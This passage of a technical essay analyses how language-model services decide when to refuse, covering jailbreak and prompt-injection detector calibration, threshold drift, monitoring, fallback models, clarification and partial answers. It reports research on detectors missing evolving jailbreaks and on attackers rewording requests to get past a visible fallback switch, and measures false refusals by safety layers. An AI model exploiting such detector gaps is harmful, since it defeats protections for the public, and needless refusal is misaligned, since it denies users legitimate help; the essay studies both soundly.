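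Biswas also measured the effect on three released detectors of prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions to the model into text it has to read. One, the larger version of Prompt-Guard-2, had a calibration error of 6.2 points on a mixture of 60 injections and 778 benign documents, but 90.7 points on the injections alone.

That second figure doesn't prove that the detector is badly calibrated, because it counts any probability below 100% on an attack as an error. In the running example, even a flagged attack should get a probability of only 0.94%, which would count as an error of 99 points. Biswas also reports severity, the average of 1 minus the score over all missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure it. This doesn't by itself show that the detectors were unusually confident when they missed attacks, because the thresholds lay between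 0.004 and 0.028, and any missed attack therefore had a severity of at least 0.97 by definition.

The low scores would mislead a program that reads them as probabilities of attack. The detection rate is more useful for setting a threshold. With each threshold fixed at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, Biswas measured detection rates from 3% to 99%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

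### Thresholds set on unrepresentative prompts

The choice of benign examples can matter more than the choice of detector. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use signals from inside a language model:

- MTK, which follows a prompt's internal representation from layer to layer and compares it with stored benign and malicious examples
- GradSafe, which compares gradients (how the model's parameters would have to change to fit a given reply) with those from safe and unsafe examples
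- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states
- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations

They added a baseline that uses only the text and flags passages with high *perplexity*, meaning that a language model assigns them low probability. They tested all five on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

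The team set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. These are the false-positive rates on the benign ToxicChat prompts.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
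| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 rates are above the 5% budget. Most are also above 9%, which is about the highest rate that chance could explain with a sample of 200 prompts. Sample size is not the main cause, because when the team set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, that threshold produced fewer false positives than the Dolly threshold did. Results on WildChat were similar, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

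For MTK and the linear probe, thresholds set on Dolly were too low for other prompts, partly because the methods' stored benign examples also included Dolly prompts. Both methods therefore scored new Dolly prompts as especially harmless. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the thresholds of Anthropic's classifiers on WildChat.

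Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, average detection across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The table shows the results of both thresholds on the running example's traffic, assuming the families are equally common.

| Policy | Daily cost at 1 malicious request in 10,000 | Daily cost at 1 in 100,000 |
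|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on Dolly | 2.53 million | 2.38 million |
| Threshold set on ToxicChat | 2.69 million | 755,000 |
| Answer everything | 5 million | 500,000 |

At the higher base rate, the threshold that exceeded its false-positive budget has a slightly lower total cost, because each missed attack has such a high cost. At the lower base rate, neither threshold is worth using. Correcting the false-positive rate therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, so the developer should recalculate the costs after every correction.

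A change in the mix of requests can also make a threshold look worse than it is. When Luo and colleagues applied their score to WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and benign jailbreak-style prompts, instead of its training data, F1 fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Adjusting only the threshold, using some labelled WildJailbreak prompts, raised F1 to 0.664.

However, F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are, and the two collections differed in that respect. After the team reweighted both to contain equal shares of harmful and benign prompts, a threshold chosen on the original data gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, against a best possible 0.796. The mix of prompts explained only part of the fall in F1. Even the best threshold could not restore F1 to its original level, because the detector's score had also become worse at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. For two other kinds of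 detector, the old threshold remained further from the best one after the same adjustment. A developer can avoid F1's dependence on the mix of prompts by tracking the false-positive rate and detection rate separately, since neither changes with the share of harmful prompts.

### Good rankings with poor detection

Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including many that no service would accept.

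In their work on Llama 3, Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds using real users' prompts. Their results show how uninformative the average can be.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at a 5% budget | Detection at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

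MTK had the highest AUROC of any detector on any of the four models, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught fewer than half as many attacks as the linear probe. The probe caught 41.6% on average, the most of any internal detector. If scores followed the bell curves assumed in the running example, an AUROC of 0.962 would mean about 57% detection at the same false-positive rate. Calculations that assume bell curves can therefore greatly overstate detection, so developers should measure it at the threshold they intend to use.

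Averages over attack families also hide failures on individual families. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the family the paper labels SAA, but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at a 5% false-positive budget. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because nearly all scored just below the first threshold. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. The perplexity baseline had a poor average but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models even at a 1% budget, so a weak detector can still usefully supplement a stronger one.

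These models are small and old, and the attackers made no attempt to evade the detectors. The team also measured how many attack prompts the detectors caught, not how many harmful answers they prevented. The detection rates are not estimates for current commercial systems, but the gap between AUROC and detection rate could arise in any detector.

Letting a detector reason before it gives a verdict can widen that gap. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to classify text as safe or unsafe. Reasoning made it more accurate overall, but at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 13.8% of unsafe text with reasoning and 40.0% without. A flag's likelihood ratio would be about 14 with reasoning and 40 without, so at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only a flag from the version without reasoning would justify refusal.

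Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. In one case, the model's estimate of the probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Once some benign requests score as high as the clearest attacks, a threshold high enough to let them through also lets most attacks through. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked worse. When Chegini and colleagues used QwQ-32B's stated confidence without reasoning, the model caught nothing on five of nine data sets at a 1% false-positive rate. They suggest that stated numbers are too coarse for setting a precise threshold.

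Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked about as well as using the better of the two, or better. On one data set, the average caught 79.2% of errors at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 70.6% for the score with reasoning and 26.6% for the score without. The tests covered only false statements in answers, so a developer would have to check whether averaging also works for malicious requests.

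### When attacks change

Jailbreaks change over time even when nobody is targeting a particular detector. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. If the number of attacks on a service stayed constant, that would mean about 27 times as many harmful answers.

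Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's new prompts itself and retrained it on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as retraining with human labels. The method depends on attacks changing gradually. If the detector labels a new kind of attack benign, retraining will reinforce the mistake. They therefore added a separate monitor, which checks whether a suspect prompt can make a model answer questions already known to be harmful. The monitor missed more attacks overall (4.1% at a 1% false-positive rate) but found some new kinds that the retrained detector had missed.

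Moving the threshold helps only if the detector still ranks the new attacks above benign requests. Biswas found both situations in tests on injections that take over a model's task. A general language model acting as a judge missed 80.5% of them at its old threshold, but its AUROC was 0.909 and its false-positive rate had fallen to 0.1%, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. ProtectAI's detector missed 69.3%, and no threshold could fix it because it usually gave benign documents higher scores than attacks (AUROC 0.424).

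When Luo and colleagues scrambled the surface of every prompt, both harmful and benign, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance. When they scrambled only the harmful prompts, it stayed between 0.85 and 0.89 because the score was picking up the scrambling. A test set in which only the attacks look strange can therefore make a detector seem robust when it isn't.

Adding examples of a missed attack to the detector may make it worse at detecting other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a third of one group of MTK's malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

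A detector may also mainly catch attacks that would have failed anyway. Luo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 100 harmful requests reworded as jailbreaks, of which 27 succeeded. With a false-positive rate of 5.7%, their filter blocked 42.5% of the failures but only 4 of the 27 successes (14.8%), so the likelihood ratio for a successful attack was only about 2.6. That ratio would barely justify refusal even if 1 request in 10,000 were an attack that would succeed. The sample is small, and automated judges decided which attacks had worked. In Biswas's tests, however, attacks that worked got past the detectors about as often as attacks that didn't.

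### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal* methods set a threshold from the ranks of past scores, without assuming a shape for their distribution. Suppose a developer has scores for 999 benign requests and uses the tenth highest as the threshold. A new benign request is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and ten of those places are above the threshold. The chance of a false refusal is therefore 1%, assuming no ties. For *n* benign scores and a false-refusal budget α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up and counted from the lowest.

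This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With 999 requests, the true false-positive rate of any one threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. The stricter method of Tong and colleagues limits the chance that the false-positive rate of the developer's own threshold exceeds the budget, but it misses more attacks.

The guarantee also does not apply to each group of users separately. If security workers send 5% of benign requests, a detector could refuse 10% of theirs and about 0.5% of everyone else's and still meet the 1% limit. Setting a threshold for each group would solve this if the developer had enough examples from each. A guarantee based on benign requests also does not ensure that the detector will catch any minimum share of attacks.

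The guarantee holds only if the old and new requests are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. It lapses when the kind of request changes. *SCOPE* (2026) set conformal thresholds for deciding when to trust a language model's judgement of two answers, with errors limited to 10%. The error rate stayed within that limit on data like those used to set the thresholds, but reached as much as 20% on a harder benchmark.

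A developer can break the guarantee by changing the prompt, even if users' behaviour stays the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a threshold that decides when a model is confident enough to answer, again with a 10% limit on errors. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the error rate to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold on examples in the new format reduced it to 6.7%. Wording the prompt more formally had little effect, so a developer can't tell which changes are safe without testing them.

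Luo and colleagues show that the true false-positive rate is at most the budget, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the developer collects more benign examples, plus the largest gap between the old and new distributions of benign scores. Collecting more old data can't reduce that gap. The gap can also make a threshold require too much evidence before it flags a prompt. The threshold they set on the original benign prompts caught 3% of harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, compared with 25% for an ideal threshold.

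### A procedure for monitoring

The developer should start by setting the threshold on a random sample of the service's recent traffic. In the running example, 10,000 requests would measure a 1% false-positive rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Reviewers need to read only the 100 or so requests that the detector flags, because the sample would probably contain at most a few malicious ones. Reweighting old examples to resemble new traffic takes less work, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that it works only if the old data include every kind of new request and each request's correct label has not changed.

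The developer then has to keep the sample up to date. Each week, it can add newly labelled requests, drop the oldest and recalculate the threshold. It helps to label extra requests that score close to the threshold, since a small change in the threshold would affect those. The developer should keep some labelled requests out of this calculation and use them to check the new threshold. Otherwise, the measured error rate will be lower than the true one.

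A random sample of requests contains too few attacks to measure detection, so the developer needs a separate test set of attacks, with results for each family. About 75 examples of a family are enough to measure a 95% detection rate to within 5 points. The set should include attacks that have recently succeeded against the model. The developer should rerun the whole set after retraining, because improving detection of one family can worsen detection of another.

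A change in benign traffic shows up quickly in the daily number of flags. If the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.05%, the running example would have 5,000 more flags a day, far more than chance would produce. The count is almost useless for monitoring attacks, because halving the detection rate would remove only 475 of about 101,000 flags, which is close to the normal random variation between days.

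The developer should decide in advance which changes will trigger a review. Flags stop being worth acting on when the false-positive rate exceeds the detection rate divided by the required likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that limit is 95% divided by 20, or 4.75%, so a review at 2% would leave time to respond. These triggers would suit the running example:

| Trigger | Response |
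|---|---|
| False-positive rate above 2% | Find out which benign requests have changed, then reset the threshold |
| Detection below 80% for any attack family | Test whether a lower threshold catches the attacks at an acceptable cost; if not, retrain or add another detector |
| New model, system prompt, detector or reasoning setting | Recalibrate and rerun the attack tests before release |
| New estimate of the base rate or costs | Recalculate the required likelihood ratio, even if both error rates are unchanged |

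## Adding a third response between answering and refusing

Under the policies so far, the model either answers or refuses, so a tiny difference in score can change the response from a full answer to a refusal. For requests near the threshold, a developer may do better with a third response, such as sending the request to a weaker model or asking the user what the answer is for.

### Chow's rule

Chow worked out when a classifier should withhold its verdict, first in 1957 and more fully in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a correct verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and withholding costs *c* whatever the truth is. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule as withholding when

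probability of the most likely class ≤ 1 − *c*

If *c* is 0.2, the classifier labels a request benign when the probability of malice is below 20% and malicious when it is above 80%. In between, it gives neither label. If *c* is above 0.5, the classifier should always choose a label, because the likelier of the two is wrong at most half the time.

Researchers call this withholding a "reject option", which is easy to confuse with refusing a user. A model that refuses treats the request as malicious, which is an error if the user is benign, whereas a classifier that withholds its verdict leaves the decision to someone or something else. For instance, *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2018) sends rejected cases to a human expert. For a refusal policy, the nearest equivalents are human review, asking the user for context, checking their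 identity, and *fallback*, which sends the request to a less capable model.

### Two thresholds and a middle band

Chow's simple rule gives both kinds of error the same cost. With *c* at 0.2, it would classify a flagged request in the running example as benign, because the probability of malice is only 0.94%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a more general principle of withholding when the best verdict has a higher expected cost than withholding. The cost of fallback also depends on who is asking, so the cost matrix needs a third row. Suppose a weaker answer costs a benign user 0.2 units and gives an attacker a tenth of the help.

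| | Malicious request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 5,000 | 0 |
| Fallback | 500 | 0.2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |

Let *B* be the cost of fallback for a benign request and *M* its cost for a malicious one. As before, *F* is the cost of a false refusal, *H* the cost of a harmful answer and *p* the probability of malice. The expected costs are *p* × *H* for answering, (1 − *p*) × *B* + *p* × *M* for fallback, and (1 − *p*) × *F* for refusing. Fallback is cheaper than answering when

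*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H* − *M*)

and cheaper than refusing when

*p* < (*F* − *B*) / (*F* − *B* + *M*)

With these costs, the model should answer when the probability of malice is below 0.2/4,500.2, or about 0.0044%, refuse when it is above 0.8/500.8, or about 0.16%, and use the fallback in between. The old break-even probability of 0.02% falls in this middle range.

The band exists only if

*B*/*F* + *M*/*H* < 1

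In this example, the third response imposes 20% of the cost of a false refusal on benign users and leaves 10% of the harm, so the sum is 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3. Refusing a random 20% of requests and answering the rest would impose the same cost on benign users but leave 80% of the harm. Any random mix of answering and refusing gives a sum of exactly 1, so a third response is useful only if its sum is below 1.

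A weaker model fails this test if it keeps 80% of the value for benign users but also 80% of the harm, because the sum is then 1 and the band disappears. Fallback works best when ordinary tasks need much less capability than attacks do. If attackers get nothing from the weaker model that they couldn't get elsewhere, *M* is zero and refusing is never better than fallback.

The table shows the effect on the running example's daily traffic, assuming as before that scores follow bell curves.

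| | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused | 154,000 | 36,000 |
| Benign requests sent to fallback | 0 | 338,000 |
| Malicious requests answered in full | 35 | 14 |
| Malicious requests sent to fallback | 0 | 85 |
| Daily cost in units | 329,000 | 218,000 |

The second policy inconveniences more than twice as many benign users, but most of them still get an answer. If the developer instead refused every request in the band, the daily cost would rise to about 446,000 units, which is higher than with a single threshold. Refusing every uncertain request can therefore be worse than having no middle category.

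A developer also needs graded scores to use the band. With only the original yes-or-no flag, flagged requests have a 0.94% chance of being malicious and unflagged ones about 0.0005%, so neither group falls between the two thresholds. Sending all flagged requests to fallback would cost about 745,000 units a day, compared with 350,000 for refusing them.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same method to robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking costs 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should act when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/19, refuse when it is above 3/5, and ask in between. Raising the cost of an unsafe action lowers the threshold for asking but leaves the threshold for refusing unchanged.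 The same holds for fallback to a weaker model only if *M* stays fixed. If the harm from the weaker model rises in proportion, both thresholds fall and the model refuses more.

### When the probabilities are poor

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed separate thresholds for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images. Chow's rule uses one number, *c*, to set both ends of the band, but a detector's errors can differ at the two ends. If its estimates were twice the true probability for nearly harmless requests but accurate for suspicious ones, the lower threshold in the fallback example should rise from 0.0044% to 0.0089%, while the upper one should stay at 0.16%.

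Setting more thresholds takes more data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that a developer can instead calibrate the scores so that one threshold works everywhere. But only about 1 in 22,500 requests at the lower threshold is malicious, so checking calibration there would take a very large labelled sample.

The survey recommends a method by Tortorella, which uses the costs to find two points on the ROC curve. In the fallback example, the curve's slope is 0.44 at the lower threshold and 16 at the upper one. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects this method with a generalised form of Chow's rule, and the two are equivalent when the probabilities are exact. Unlike Chow's rule, the ROC method needs only a good ranking of requests, not exact probabilities, but the slopes still depend on the base rate.

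Scores can also be too coarse for a middle band. Derner asked language models to classify each instruction ten times and used the votes as probabilities. Depending on the model and its settings, all ten votes were the same for 74% to 98% of instructions, so most instructions got one of a few extreme probabilities. In two of the six setups, a system that used only the votes to decide asked about every instruction unanimously classified as clear, and it never carried out a clear instruction.

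Combining the votes with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this. On household instructions, the combined system had an average cost of 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the model simply chose a response and 0.57 when the prompt also stated the costs. It needed eleven model outputs per decision instead of one, and it carried out only 72% of clear instructions immediately, compared with 92% for the simple prompt. In new settings, it had a significantly lower cost than the prompt with stated costs in only two of the six setups.

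Derner also tried using Saerens and colleagues' expectation-maximisation method to correct the probabilities for a new mix of instructions. In new robot settings, where the mix had changed, this raised the average cost from 0.052 to 0.213. A developer should therefore test this correction on labelled requests before relying on it.

### When the costs are unknown

A developer who can't specify the error costs can instead limit the share of each class on which the classifier abstains. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that starts with an abstention band covering the whole ROC curve and narrows it from both ends until both shares are within their limits. The method doesn't require a base rate either.

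An earlier method limits only the total share of cases withheld. On a data set about abalone, a kind of shellfish, that method was given a 10% limit and assumed equal error costs. It withheld 30% of the rarer class and correctly identified only 46% of the rest of that class. The new method withheld 9% of the rarer class and correctly identified 78% of the rest.

Most of this improvement came from the assumption about costs. When Guan and colleagues weighted a missed rare case twice as heavily as a false alarm in the earlier method, that method also identified 78% and withheld 11%. Separate limits therefore imply a judgement about costs, as a false-positive budget does.

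Refusal policies would also need a finer search than the published method, which changes the false-positive rate in steps of one percentage point. In the running example, each step affects about 100,000 benign requests a day. The limit for malicious requests requires a realistic sample of attacks.

### Training the classifier and the band together

Most developers can train the classifier first and set the band afterwards, which lets them reuse an existing detector and change the thresholds whenever the costs change. The drawback, according to Hendrickx and colleagues, is that the classifier is trained without regard to which cases it will not have to decide. Training the classifier and setting the band together lets the classifier ignore those cases and fit the rest better, but even a small change in the costs may then require retraining the whole model.

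Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that two classifiers, one for each end of the band, can reproduce Chow's rule without estimating probabilities, because each only has to determine which side of its own boundary a case is on. Sousa and Cardoso note that if the classifiers are trained separately, their boundaries can cross, which leaves some cases with contradictory classifications. Their method trains both boundaries together and prevents them from crossing.

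For a refusal policy, it is usually better to set the band after training, because the base rate and costs can change within weeks. Joint training makes more sense when the costs are stable and the classifier performs poorly because it uses capacity on cases that would go to review anyway.

### RISA

*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to correct a language model's refusals. The system lets the model respond, checks whether the response is a refusal, and scores the prompt from 0 to 1, with higher scores for prompts the model should refuse. Fixed rules score clear cases 0.05 or 0.95, and a linear probe of the model's internal state scores the rest. If no rule applies and the prompt is too unlike the probe's training data, RISA keeps the original response.

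| Score | If the model refused | If the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Ask it to try again with safety guidance | Keep the answer |
| Middle | Keep the refusal | Keep the answer |
| High | Keep the refusal | Replace the answer with a fixed refusal |

The middle band is like Chow's reject option because RISA abstains and the original model's decision stands, so the user still gets either an answer or a refusal. Chang and colleagues set the thresholds with a conformal method that allows a 5% error rate at each end. The lower and upper thresholds were 0.39 and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.57 and 0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.57 and 0.70 for Qwen3-4B.

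The table shows results before and after adding RISA. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and the false refusals are on benign prompts that look risky.

| Model | HarmBench prompts refused | Unsafe answers on HarmBench | False refusals on OR-Bench | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68% → 90% | 20% → 7% | 26% → 24% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67% → 98% | 29% → 2% | 4% → 8% | 4% → 14% |
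| Qwen3-4B | 77% → 95% | 6% → 1% | 55% → 46% | 7% → 13% |

RISA made all three models refuse more harmful prompts, but false refusals rose in four of the six comparisons. Only two of the six changes in false refusals were statistically significant: a decrease for Qwen3 on OR-Bench and an increase for Llama on XSTest.

Some of the added refusals prevented little harm because the answers they replaced were mostly safe already. On Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful prompts, RISA raised Llama's refusal rate from 50% to 94%, but only 3% of Llama's original responses were unsafe.

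Correcting false refusals was harder than adding refusals. Across the three models, RISA triggered a second attempt for 117 of the 196 benign prompts that the models had refused, but the models often refused again. On OR-Bench, Qwen3 made second attempts at 42% of the prompts, but these alone lowered its false-refusal rate by only about 10 percentage points.

Second attempts can also weaken protection against harmful prompts. RISA triggered them for 10 of the 907 harmful prompts that the models had correctly refused. For Llama on HarmBench, the rate of unsafe answers was 1% when RISA could only add refusals and 2% when it could also trigger second attempts. Raising the upper threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 weakened protection more, reducing refusals on Do-Not-Answer by 10 to 17 percentage points while reducing false refusals by no more than 3 points on either benign set.

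RISA refused 537 of the 593 harmful prompts that the models had answered (91%) and 37 of the 704 benign ones (5%). The likelihood ratio is about 17, which justifies refusal if 1 request in 10,000 is malicious but not if 1 in 100,000 is. The ratio is probably higher for ordinary traffic, because the benign prompts were chosen to look risky, and RISA changed only 54 of 13,416 answers to ordinary mathematics and science questions. However, the models are small, and the tests didn't include attackers trying to deceive RISA.

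### Comparing the middle options

| Option | Delay | Main expense | What an attacker learns | How a benign user recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | One more message | An extra reply and the user's time | Which explanations work | Explains the purpose |
| Human review | Minutes to days | Staff time for every case | The final decision | Waits |
| Identity check | Minutes to weeks | Mostly one check per user | Which credentials to steal or fake | Passes the check, which also helps with later requests |
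| Fallback | Almost none | Running a second model | That the detector flagged the request, if the switch is visible | Uses the weaker answer |

Clarification is worthwhile only if the reply could change the decision. Derner's condition for asking is that the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the later decision must be less than the cost of the best immediate response. Some of the system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested instruct the model to ask one question when missing context could change whether it should answer, and otherwise to answer or refuse the request as written.

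Suppose 90% of benign users and 50% of malicious ones can give a convincing explanation. If a request has a 0.03% chance of being malicious, a convincing explanation lowers it to 0.017%, below the break-even probability of 0.02%, so the model should answer. For a flagged request, the same explanation lowers the probability from 0.94% to 0.53%, so the model should still refuse. To change that decision, benign users would have to be about 48 times as likely as malicious users to give a convincing explanation, which is implausible when an attacker can invent an explanation, as Wybitul warned.

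Derner tested how a robot responds to insistence by scripting a user to confirm each unsafe instruction when the robot asked about it. The full system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any setup, but a cheaper version carried out one after the user confirmed it. The scripted user only repeated the request, so the test doesn't measure how well the system resists a persuasive false reason.

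Current models may also need training or instructions to ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation, and another in which AI agents made up missing details instead of asking. These tests mostly concern what a user means, which is easier to find out by asking than whether the user is honest.

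Human review costs about the same whoever sent the request. Even if reviewers never make mistakes, review can be the best response only when it costs less than a false refusal, which costs $5 in the running example. If each review takes three minutes and costs $3, reviewing all 100,940 flagged requests would take about 630 people working eight-hour days and cost about 61,000 units a day, compared with 100,000 for refusing them all.

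That saving disappears if reviewers wrongly approve more than about 0.8% of the malicious requests, because each wrong approval does 5,000 units of harm. Reviewers are unlikely to be that accurate when more than 99% of the cases they see are benign, and the estimate leaves out what users lose by waiting. Review suits a small number of requests where a false refusal would be very harmful and the user can wait.

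Identity checks can cause the longest delay, but one check can cover many later requests. They therefore suit people who regularly do sensitive work better than someone with a single unusual question.

For most borderline requests, falling back to a weaker model is the best of the four options because a benign user gets something useful immediately. Anthropic does this for some flagged Claude conversations. The weaker model still gives an attacker partial help, and an attacker who can see the switch can reword the request until the main model answers. Hiding the switch would make this harder, but benign users would not know why the answer was poor or that a better one was available. If the switch is visible and users can apply for verification, benign users can use the weaker answer now and seek full access for later work.

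## Giving part of an answer

The main model can answer only part of a borderline request, instead of falling back to a weaker model that answers all of it. For instance, it can explain how a kind of attack works without supplying the commands. The developer then has to decide how much detail to allow, and for some requests a partial answer is the worst choice.

### Choosing the level of detail

Let *a* be the level of detail in an answer, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full answer. Let *B*(*a*) be the benefit to a benign user and *H*(*a*) the harm from a malicious one, both compared with refusing. If *p* is the probability of malice, the answer has an expected value of

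(1 − *p*) × *B*(*a*) − *p* × *H*(*a*)

and the best level of detail is the one that maximises it. In the running example, a full answer is worth 1 unit to a benign user and does 5,000 units of harm in the hands of a malicious one. Refusing is worth zero.

Suppose benefit and harm both rise in straight lines, so that *B* = *a* and *H* = 5,000*a*. The expected value is then

*a* × [(1 − *p*) − 5,000*p*]

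The part in brackets doesn't depend on *a*. If it is positive, more detail is always better, so the model should answer in full. If it is negative, the model should refuse. At the break-even probability of 0.02%, every level of detail is worth zero. A partial answer is never better than both a full answer and a refusal, so a developer loses nothing by using a hard threshold.

Now suppose that the early details bring most of the benefit and the late ones most of the harm, with *B* = √*a* and *H* = 5,000*a*². At the break-even probability, the expected value is almost exactly √*a* − *a*². This is highest where its slope is zero:

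1 / (2√*a*) = 2*a*, which gives *a* ≈ 0.40

An answer at this level keeps 63% of the benefit and 16% of the harm. It is worth 0.47 units, while answering fully and refusing are both worth zero.

Reversing the curves removes the advantage. With *B* = *a*² and *H* = 5,000√*a*, the expected value at break-even is about *a*² − √*a*, which is negative at every level between 0 and 1. The largest loss is 0.47 units, at a level of 0.40.

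At the break-even probability, a partial answer is therefore worthwhile if it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. Fallback has to meet the same condition. Curved lines alone are not enough, because if benefit and harm both followed √*a*, a partial answer would always keep equal shares of both and again gain nothing.

Real requests can have any of these shapes:

- **Early benefit, late harm.** Somebody asks how phishing emails deceive people. A general account of the tricks is most of what an office worker needs to spot one, while a fraudster wants a finished email written for a particular victim.
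- **Straight lines.** Somebody asks for 500 versions of a fundraising message. Each extra version is worth about as much as the one before, both to a charity and to a fraudster posing as one.
- **Early harm, late benefit.** Somebody asks for the vulnerabilities in a piece of code. An intruder needs only one way in, but the owner has to close them all. A list of three flaws out of ten gives the intruder nearly everything and leaves the owner exposed.

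The choice of which details to leave out also matters. For the code request, explaining how to fix every flaw but withholding working exploits would help the owner much more than a shortened list would. A skilled intruder could still work backwards from the fixes.

The next table gives the best level of detail for other probabilities of malice, with *B* = √*a* and *H* = 5,000*a*². Refusing is worth zero in every row.

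| Probability of malice | Best level of detail | Value at that level | Value of a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.01% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.02% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.28 | −4.0 |
| 0.94% (a flagged request) | 0.03 | 0.13 | −46 |

Partial answers help most near the break-even probability. For a flagged request, the best answer contains very little detail, and any level of detail above about 0.08 is worse than refusing. If the developer answered every flagged request at the level that is best at break-even, the service would lose almost 700,000 units a day more than if it refused them all. The level of detail therefore has to fall as the score rises.

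These curves are only illustrative. Because √*a* rises infinitely steeply at zero, giving some answer is always better than refusing under this formula. With realistic curves, refusing would be best if the probability of malice were high enough.

### Safe-completion training

In August 2025, OpenAI published a method for training models to give partial answers, which it calls *safe-completion*. OpenAI's older o3 model had given numbers in answer to the question about igniting fireworks. GPT-5, trained with the new method, declined to give currents, battery types or wire lengths. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of the numbers. A licensed operator with the data sheet could use that template, but a student who needed the numbers for a physics exercise would get little from it.

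The training has two stages. OpenAI first gives a reasoning model each prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and records its reasoning and answer. After discarding unsafe answers, it trains the new model to produce the rest from the prompt alone. The answers take one of three forms:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it
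- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if the model can't safely meet any part of the request

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and learns from the reward each one receives. Two other models score every answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and

reward = helpfulness × safety

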